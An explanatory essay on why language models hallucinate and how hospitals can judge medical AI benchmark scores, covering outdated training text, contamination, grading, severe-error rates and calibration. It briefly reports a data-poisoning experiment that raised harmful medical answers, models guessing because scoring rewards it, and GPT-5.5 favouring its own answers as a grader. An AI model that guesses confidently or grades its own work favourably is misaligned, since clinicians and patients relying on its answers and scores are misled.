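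The theorem gives no reason to expect an error in the case of the man with the sore back, because the warning about ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs appears on many pages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) was the first paper to link hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala stress that their argument does not cover facts that tend to appear repeatedly, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums.

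Language models sometimes invent references, which has caused trouble in court. "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" cites a case in which lawyers had to pay $5,000 for submitting research that contained made-up cases. Publications usually appear in several places in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. It may do so because it lacks the capacity to store so many titles. The same is presumably true of well-known court decisions. A worker with an overtime claim could still get an invented case from a model, but a better model or a legal database could prevent this.

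### Why expert text tends to favour the truth

Training can push a model towards the truth even though the training penalty does not depend on whether text is true, a feature some critics call "epistemic indifference". Pharmacists, regulators and textbook authors who write about ibuprofen mostly agree because they are describing the same drug, while their mistakes vary. The claims their texts share are therefore usually true, and a model lowers its penalty by learning them.

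Suppose that 95 of every 100 pages on taking ibuprofen with lisinopril warn of kidney damage, and the other five call the combination harmless. The model's average penalty for choosing between these claims is lowest, about 0.20, when it gives the warning a probability of 0.95. Equal probabilities would raise the penalty to 0.69. A program that samples from the lowest-penalty probabilities will call the combination harmless one time in twenty. It will never do so if it always picks the most likely continuation.

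Training can push a model more strongly toward accuracy when facts follow from rules. No training text contains every sum, so a model that learns to add will predict new sums better than one that has only memorized the sums in its training text. Something similar may happen with dose calculations or the effects of a class of drugs.

Producing one word at a time does not undermine any of this, as Kalai and colleagues argue. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so predicting tokens and modelling whole documents are the same task. In practice, as Kalai and Vempala mention, a model with limited computation may begin a sentence that it cannot finish accurately, such as "This reaction was first reported in". An author can dictate a book from start to end only after writing many drafts, and a thinking trace gives the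 model some room for drafting.

### Errors copied from the training text

The same pressure works against the truth when most of the text is wrong. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proof that the training text contains no errors, so they expect real error rates to be higher. In medicine, text often becomes wrong because it goes out of date. A recommendation that stood for fifteen years fills textbooks, leaflets and forum posts, while its replacement has had only a few months to appear in them.

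Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, its reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs may help a little. Eight models, all now old, gave the outdated verdict on 32 to 41 per cent of the questions. There were only three possible verdicts, so blind guessing would have produced the outdated one about a third of the time. The results therefore show that the models did not know the current answers, but they are weak evidence that the models had learned the old ones.

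Vladika and colleagues found that the titles of older Cochrane reviews tended to appear more often in the open training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. On a larger set of questions, models also did worse on those from recent years, and the decline began with questions from well before their training data ended.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) better distinguishes inherited errors from random ones. Each of its 721 questions offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible options that matched neither guideline, and "I don't know". GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 per cent, and the other two wrong options only 2.9 per cent combined. If it had been guessing when it went wrong, it should have chosen those two options about twice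 as often as the outdated one, but it chose them about a fifth as often. Some of this difference may be because an old recommendation looks more like a correct answer than an invented one does. Still, the results fit inherited error much better than random error.

Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff date. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. If so, a hospital can't protect itself just by asking the seller for the cutoff date, because a guideline published a year earlier may still be too rare in the training text to outweigh the one it replaced.

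Some medical claims that models learn from their training data were never sound. *Same child, different risk*, a study of bias in answers about childhood obesity, cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok 3 drew on retracted stem-cell papers in their answers. People can also plant errors deliberately. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes an experiment in which adding a small amount of medical misinformation to the training data made harmful answers more common, though the models still did well on common benchmarks.

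Post-training removes some famous misconceptions, but the people who rate answers are probably less good at noticing a dose that changed last spring.

### Poor fit and unfamiliar questions

A model can make errors even when its training text contains all the relevant facts, because its design can't represent them. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because its prediction depends only on "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

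Modern models take in far more context, but they have their own blind spots. The model that miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK receives the word as four chunks, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. Writing the letters out one by one helped, but more text about spelling might not have helped much. A better model can avoid this kind of error, which is one reason to be careful with results from old models.

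Models also make errors on questions that differ from their training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because such questions are rare in ordinary text. The same may happen when a question concerns a patient with three illnesses and an unusual combination of drugs. Each drug is familiar, but few people have written about the combination, so the likeliest continuation may be advice for a more typical patient.

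### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that any language model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate. Its proof comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and can't do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version, which starts with a list of every possible model and a list of every possible question. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, does the same for the second question and the second model, and continues down the lists, so every model is wrong at least once.

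The argument is valid, but it defines "truth" only to contradict the models' answers. The effect of ibuprofen on the kidneys does not depend on what a model answers. Mohsin and colleagues also use a problem whose answers are independent of the models, which is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case, so a model that has to answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. Very few medical or legal questions resemble this problem.

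An infinite number of errors may not matter in practice, because there are infinitely many questions nobody will ask, such as those more than a million words long. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs while its chance of failing on the next one is as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data. The proof assumes nothing about how one answer relates to another, so the model seems to need examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask, and nobody has such data for birthdays or rare drug reactions.

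Kalai and colleagues think that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this system to never hallucinate because it is badly calibrated, as measured by δ, since its output looks nothing like the training text. They note that language models can also abstain when uncertain, although common scoring rules reward them for guessing.

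Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the problem comes from producing statements that were not in the training data. If true statements are rare and the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, a model that produces unseen statements will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone will not fix this. These conditions hold for birthdays, but not where the model has learned a rule that separates true statements from false ones, as with sums.

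A system can avoid every error by always abstaining, but then it is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong, and proves that in some areas of mathematics no program can cover every question that has a provable answer. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises a similar worry from ordinary experience. People want a model to work out 1 × 2 without having seen it, using the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. Any system that goes beyond its examples in this way will sometimes be wrong, because the future need not resemble the past. Xu is right that nobody can rule out such errors, but nobody can rule them out for a GP either, since she also treats patients unlike any she has seen. The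 useful measure for a hospital is how many of its own questions the model can answer at an error rate the hospital would accept.

A system that can look facts up can answer more questions without guessing. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training text could help, since it would hold facts that the model has seen but failed to retain. The theorem does not rule out such a system being right about a rare reaction if the report is in the database and the search finds it. In Guan and colleagues' tests, though, the effect of adding search tools on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 per cent to a gain of about 14 per cent.

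The model also has to use what it finds. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the updated guideline along with each question. Every model recognised that the advice had changed more often than it fully applied the change, by 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model. Two clinicians assessed 300 answers, a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The models had only partly applied the new advice in 144 of these answers, and 61 of those 144 were clinically wrong.

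## Judging what a benchmark score shows

To show a hospital how often a model goes wrong, the seller usually offers a benchmark score, and the scores are high. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, the two best models got 94.7 per cent right, compared with 87 per cent for human experts and a pass mark of 60 per cent. Experts still lead on MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams, by 90 per cent to 83.8 per cent.

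Other exams give similar results. Four models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on Japan's national medical exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes MedQA scores as now too close to the ceiling to separate the leading models.

A hospital would gladly hire a young doctor who scored 94.7 per cent. The same score is weaker evidence about a model.

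### Why an exam is better evidence about a person

The few hundred questions on a medical exam cover a tiny part of what a doctor does. They work as evidence because abilities go together in people. A candidate who picks the right blood-pressure drug in a written case has usually followed senior doctors around a ward and talked to patients who take that drug. She can probably tell when a patient has misunderstood her, and she remembers what he said five minutes ago. The exam tests none of this, but supervised practice covers much of it before she works alone.

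Abilities that go together in people can occur separately in a language model. A person who couldn't count the letters in a short word would not pass a medical exam, but a language model that miscounts them can still pass.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) borrow a concept from psychology to describe the problem in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists need the concept because they can't measure depression directly, as they could measure temperature with a thermometer. They check a depression questionnaire by asking whether its scores match psychiatrists' diagnoses, whether its items cover the recognised symptoms, and whether it agrees with other measures of depression. Researchers have likewise compared doctors' exam scores with their later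 careers.

Alaa and colleagues tried something similar for MedQA. For each question, they searched a large hospital's records for ten notes in which a doctor had settled on the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. They then tested models on both the questions and the notes. Their main measure, α, is the share of hospital cases a model got right among those matched to exam questions it had answered correctly. If the exam predicted performance perfectly, α would be close to 1.

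GPT-4 got 71 per cent of the exam questions right but only 28 per cent of the hospital cases. When it got an exam question right, it got the matching hospital case right 29 per cent of the time (α = 0.29), so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting how it would do on a matching patient. The link was a little stronger for the other six models, whose α exceeded their overall accuracy on the hospital cases by 3 to 14 points. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54 per cent) but higher on the hospital cases (48 per cent).

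These are old models, and the comparison is rough. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, which lowered its score but may have had little to do with its medical knowledge. One case can also be much harder than another with the same diagnosis, and a record shows what the doctor decided, which may have been wrong. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the method is still useful. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well the two agree, which they could do without releasing any patient data. A developer could then choose a benchmark validated by hospitals similar to its customers.

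Few buyers can wait for that, so they have to examine the benchmark themselves, beginning with the cases in it.

### What the benchmark sampled

Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its cases also contain less irrelevant detail than real patient records. An exam question about the man with the sore back would mention lisinopril because the answer depends on it, but his real record might list it among a dozen other drugs, along with an old knee operation and administrative notes.

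Benchmarks contain very few questions of some kinds. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a finding that suicide and self-harm account for less than 0.7 per cent of the questions in medical benchmarks. A model could get all of these questions wrong and its score would drop by less than one percentage point.

The mix of cases can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose two invented models are tested on a benchmark with equal numbers of common and rare conditions, but only 5 per cent of a hospital's patients have a rare one.

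| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on common cases | 98 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Right on rare cases | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Score on the benchmark | 89 per cent | 93.5 per cent |
| Score on the hospital's patients | 97.1 per cent | 96.7 per cent |
| Errors in 2,000 patients: common cases | 38 | 57 |
| Errors in 2,000 patients: rare cases | 20 | 10 |

Model A scores lower than model B on the benchmark but higher in the hospital, where its accuracy is 97.1 per cent. About a third of its errors there involve the one patient in twenty with a rare condition. If missing a rare disease does more harm than a mistake about a common one, the hospital may still prefer model B, but it can only make that choice if the seller reports results for rare and common conditions separately.

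### Whether the model had seen the questions

MedQA is public, and many websites have copied it, so a model's training text may contain the questions and their answers. This is called contamination. Researchers usually can't see the training data, so they look for signs of contamination.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the four answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The best models did so for about a quarter of the questions. This suggests that they had seen those questions before, but a model can sometimes infer an unseen question from distinctive choices. On average, models correctly answered 88.4 per cent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 per cent of the rest. Having seen a question before may not explain all of this gap, because easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Familiarity probably adds only a few points to a score.

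Evidence from Poland supports the same conclusion. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If models had memorised the older exams, signs of contamination should have been much weaker for 2026, but they weren't.

Preventing contamination is easier than detecting it. *LiveClin* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark that its developers refresh to keep leaked questions out. The best models tested on it still trailed chief physicians. Another method is to keep some cases secret. Wu and colleagues released 30 per cent of their NOHARM benchmark and held back the rest. To see how contamination would affect scores, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated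 showed this pattern.

### Whether small changes alter the answer

If a model can identify that a patient needs only reassurance, it should still be able to when somebody rewords the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions.

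Lasik and colleagues made the same substitution in some Polish questions. In others, they removed options such as "C and D are both correct" and had the model mark every correct answer, or had it list all the true statements without giving it combinations to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the answer choices from the three benchmarks where this was possible.

| Study | Change | Model | Before, per cent | After, per cent |
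|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Right answer becomes "None of the other answers" | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| | | o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 |
| | | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 |
| Lasik and colleagues | Restructured questions | Qwen3.5-122B, the best of those tested | 77.3 | 47.0 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | No answer choices | Average of twelve models | 82.3 | 50.9 |

Some of the fall in scores comes from the test being harder, so the whole fall can't be read as the share of each score that was never real knowledge. Lasik and colleagues gave credit only when a model judged every statement in a set correctly. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. Bedi and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we don't know how many marks a doctor would lose when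 the familiar answer is removed.

Another problem with removing the choices is that some questions can't be answered without them. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, and without the options a model can't know which one the examiner had in mind. Nananukul and Kejriwal included such questions, so the 31-point drop they found probably exaggerates the effect. Lasik and colleagues removed the choices only from questions that made sense without them. Their best model averaged 63 per cent on these, against 75 per cent on the ordinary exams. The two sets of questions differ, but this 12-point gap seems a fairer estimate of how much the choices help.

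Other changes do not affect the difficulty of the questions, so their effects on a model's answers are harder to explain away. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), reordering the answer options changed 59.1 per cent of a medical model's answers. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* also reports inconsistent answers to clinical multiple-choice questions, especially from smaller models. Lasik and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered too. An earlier version of the instructions included a sample answer, which some models tended to copy. With simpler instructions and limits on the form of the reply, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8 to 55.8 per cent.

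The two reasoning models that Bedi and colleagues tested lost the least accuracy, which suggests that models are becoming less fragile in this way. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. A hospital can test a model itself in an afternoon by reordering and rewording fifty of its own questions and counting how many answers change.

### How the answers were graded

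Grading can make a model look worse than it is. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Australian clinical policy, at first used a program that accepted only exact matches with the answer key. The program rejected "the entire limb" because the key had an underscore between the last two words. After *AusClinBench* converted nine questions to a fixed choice of answers, the number of apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77.

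Sometimes the answer key is doubtful. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. No clinician checked those classifications, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Still, a half-point lead at the top of the table means very little when the key may be unreliable for several per cent of the questions.

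A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free-text answers have to be read and judged. Doctors are slow and expensive, so most researchers use another language model for this. Lasik and colleagues compared such a grader with medical experts on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 and the model accepted 270, nearly a quarter more. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score medical answers for several kinds of harm and found that the models differed in how severely they scored each kind. One gave social harm scores about twice the panel's average, while another gave factual harm scores less than half the panel's average. They used the median so that no single model would decide the result, although one of the five had also written the answers.

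Marking only the final answer hides bad reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined small open models on the Spanish exam for specialist training. Between 13 and 38 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the model, came with a wrong reason for rejecting another option. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a score based on final answers is useful for comparing systems but doesn't show whether a model relied on the right evidence. A GP who learns from such an explanation could apply the faulty reasoning to her next patient.

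### Which errors counted

Exams penalize every wrong answer equally, even though a doctor who recommends an unnecessary blood test has made a much smaller mistake than one who restarts a drug that nearly killed the patient.

NOHARM (Wu et al.) takes account of this difference. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on real questions from GPs to specialists at Stanford. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

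The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 ratings. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe if the omitted action was rated 9 or the recommended action was rated 1, but only if all three raters agreed.

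In the 2026 version, the 20 recent models and four clinical tools in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. Most of these errors were omissions. Even the worst model had a lower error rate than doing nothing, which had a rate of 37 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variants of each case, adding or changing details that specialists agreed should make no difference to the advice. Every model did worse on these variants. The four clinical tools, which all use retrieval, made the fewest severe errors, and their performance dropped less on the variants than that of general models.

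The automatic grader behind these rates was strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the GP who asked. The severe-error rate therefore reflects what could happen if a GP followed the answer exactly and added nothing, not how many patients were injured. The raters mostly worked in academic hospitals, the questions concerned puzzling outpatient cases rather than emergencies, and the models could not consult the patient's chart.

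The grader was strict with every system, so its strictness distorts the comparison between them less. The grader also agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A bigger concern for a buyer is that several commercial products scored lower when cases were typed in by hand than when the same systems were tested through automated access. The two sets of tests took place on different dates, which may explain some of the gap, but doctors use the version that scored lower.

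### How many cases the test included

Suppose a seller reports that its model made no severe errors in 100 cases. If the true rate of severe errors were 3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of seeing none in 100 cases. The result therefore does not rule out a rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean 600 answers with a severe error each year in a hospital whose doctors ask 20,000 questions a year. To show by the same standard that the rate is below one in a thousand, the seller would need about 3,000 cases with no severe errors.

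The problem is worse for a single department. A model that gets all ten cardiology cases on a test right could still make a severe error in one out of four cardiology cases in general.

Adding variants of the same cases to a benchmark improves the precision of its score less than adding the same number of new cases would. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but a model that fails on a case tends to fail on its variants as well. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at between 0.5 and 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 items then estimate an error rate about as precisely as 115 to 185 independent cases would. A vendor advertising "1,100 clinical tests" probably won't account for this, although Wu and colleagues do in their margins of error.

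### When two benchmarks disagree

NOHARM ranks clinical tools above general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In the version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version said the study's design had "fundamental flaws" but accepted that general models may well score highly on standardised tests.

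In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported results that favoured OpenEvidence. They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. None of the three general models won more often than it lost, and GPT-5.5 came last, with a loss rate 21.1 points higher than its win rate.

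Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. The *Nature Medicine* study took its real questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and doctors may take different problems to different tools. Its 12 graders came from one institution and scored each answer separately, whereas Feng and colleagues matched graders to questions by specialty and showed them two answers side by side.

Their own study has weaknesses too. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors it contacted completed it. The typical rating took about two minutes, which is long enough to form an impression of two answers but not to check their facts. Longer answers tended to get better marks for accuracy, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one. But OpenEvidence also did better on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, though by a smaller margin. When GPT-5.5 graded the answers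 instead of the physicians, it strongly favoured its own.

NOHARM's result adds some support for the clinical tools, because its specialists rated possible actions in advance rather than judging the style of an answer. But the ranking seems to depend on whose questions the researchers used. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of system should collect a few hundred questions from its own doctors and have its own specialists grade the answers blind. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, points to a larger gap, the lack of independent evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health.

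### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 testing twelve models on all 3,076 multiple-choice questions. Anyone can repeat the test when a new version appears, and every model answers the same questions, whereas doctors see different patients. Alaa and colleagues criticize benchmarks but expect them to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. Most researchers can't afford to run a trial inside a hospital, and a simulated patient is another constructed test that somebody has to validate.

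A bad score is also more informative than a good one. A model that gets a third of the licensing questions wrong, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, is not ready to advise a GP, even if the exam has faults. A hospital can use the exam to rule out such a model for a few cents, so its specialists only spend time evaluating the models that remain.

Critics of benchmarks also tend to compare models with an ideal that human experts don't meet. A GP who writes to a specialist doesn't know how often that specialist leaves out something important. When outside specialists reviewed the advice that Stanford's specialists had given in the NOHARM cases, they adjusted it or filled in missing details of the case 61 per cent of the time. Most of the changes were minor, but a strict grader would have counted some of them as omissions. In a trial on the same cases, generalist physicians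 scored lower than many of the models, even when the physicians had AI assistance. A severe-error rate of 3 per cent is alarming by itself, but it is hard to judge until somebody measures the same rate for the people who now do the job.

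## Setting how sure the model must be before it answers

A model can make fewer severe errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A supervisor will usually think better of a junior doctor for saying "I'm not sure, let me check", but most benchmarks give abstaining the same score as making up an answer.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses a date, and no chance if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release, so they will tend to end up with models that guess.

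Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent benchmarks score "I don't know" and found that nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

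*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows how much this scoring can hide by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first get each question alone, then with an instruction that only right answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right, per cent | Wrong, per cent | No answer, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
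| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, only right answers count | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, only right answers count | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, but it was wrong on most of the questions it had previously declined to answer. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9.

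### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for errors and tell the model so in the question. The instruction sets a confidence target, t, and asks for an answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

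which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Setting t to zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 50 per cent chance on each of the other 40. On average, it will get 57 of the first group right and 3 wrong. If it also answers the second group, it will get an average of 20 right and 20 wrong.

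| Scoring | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the uncertain 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy (t = 0) | 77 | 57 |
| t = 0.5 | 54 | 54 |
| t = 0.75 | 8 | 48 |
| t = 0.9 | −130 | 30 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, and so does NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by proposing to state the penalty in the question and to use it in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. Stating the penalty lets one model do best under every scoring rule by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a cautious model does best under some rules and a bolder one under others.

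In practice, models adjust too little to a stated confidence target. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a February 2026 trial of such targets on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the target rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. A hospital can't make these models 90 per cent reliable by writing "answer only if you are 90 per cent sure" in the instructions. Patients rarely state a target when they ask about painkillers, so a model that does well on such a test may still guess in ordinary use.

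### Measuring calibration

A confidence target is only useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers usually group a model's answers by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent. For each group, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

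Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95 per cent confidence and gets 54 of them right, or 90 per cent. It gives another 40 with 50 per cent confidence and gets 14 right, or 35 per cent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 15 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points.

Even a model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it always states zero confidence. Average accuracy can also mislead. The invented model above is right 77 per cent of the time if it answers all 100 questions, which seems to meet a target of 75 per cent, but 40 of those answers have only a 50 per cent chance of being right. An assessor should therefore look at the least confident answers that the system would still give.

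OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration got worse in post-training, based on the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions. Later measurements use different tasks, so they don't show whether calibration has improved since then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent when no reported accuracy had reached 30 per cent. Those models must have stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

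Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured abstention and calibration together. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions chosen to be beyond what the models could be expected to know. A quarter concerned invented people, places and works, a quarter events after the model's training, and a quarter obscure but true facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. Their overall score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, gives 30 per cent of the weight to abstaining or hedging, 45 per cent to avoiding flat false statements, and 25 per cent to calibration on the questions the model answered without hedging. These are six of the 14 models:

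| Model | Overall score | Abstained or hedged, per cent | Flatly wrong, per cent | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 74 | 16 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.80 | 86 | 11 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.59 | 57 | 32 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 57 | 39 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.41 | 28 | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 28 | 65 | 70 |

The top two models have nearly the same overall score but would suit different users. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained more than any other model, but its confidence in the answers it did give poorly predicted whether they were right. Claude 5 Sonnet answered more often, and its confidence would be much more useful to a GP deciding which answers to check.

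The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A program labelled the answers, and when two people labelled a sample of 560, they counted about 14 percentage points more abstaining and hedging than the program had. The program's errors also varied between families of models, although the four Claude models in the study took the top four places either way. Şenol and colleagues also tested every model without a thinking trace, though many people use them with one.

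### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works with any model and needs almost no extra resources, but the number may not mean what it appears to. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer. The median model did so in only 36 per cent of those cases. Two Claude models often reported figures such as 0.95 instead, perhaps reflecting confidence in the decision to decline. Software that treated such a figure as the chance of a right answer would be badly wrong.

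Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such inconsistency as typical of answers a model gives without enough knowledge.

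The SimpleQA trial included a simple version of this check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right before check, per cent | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
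| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

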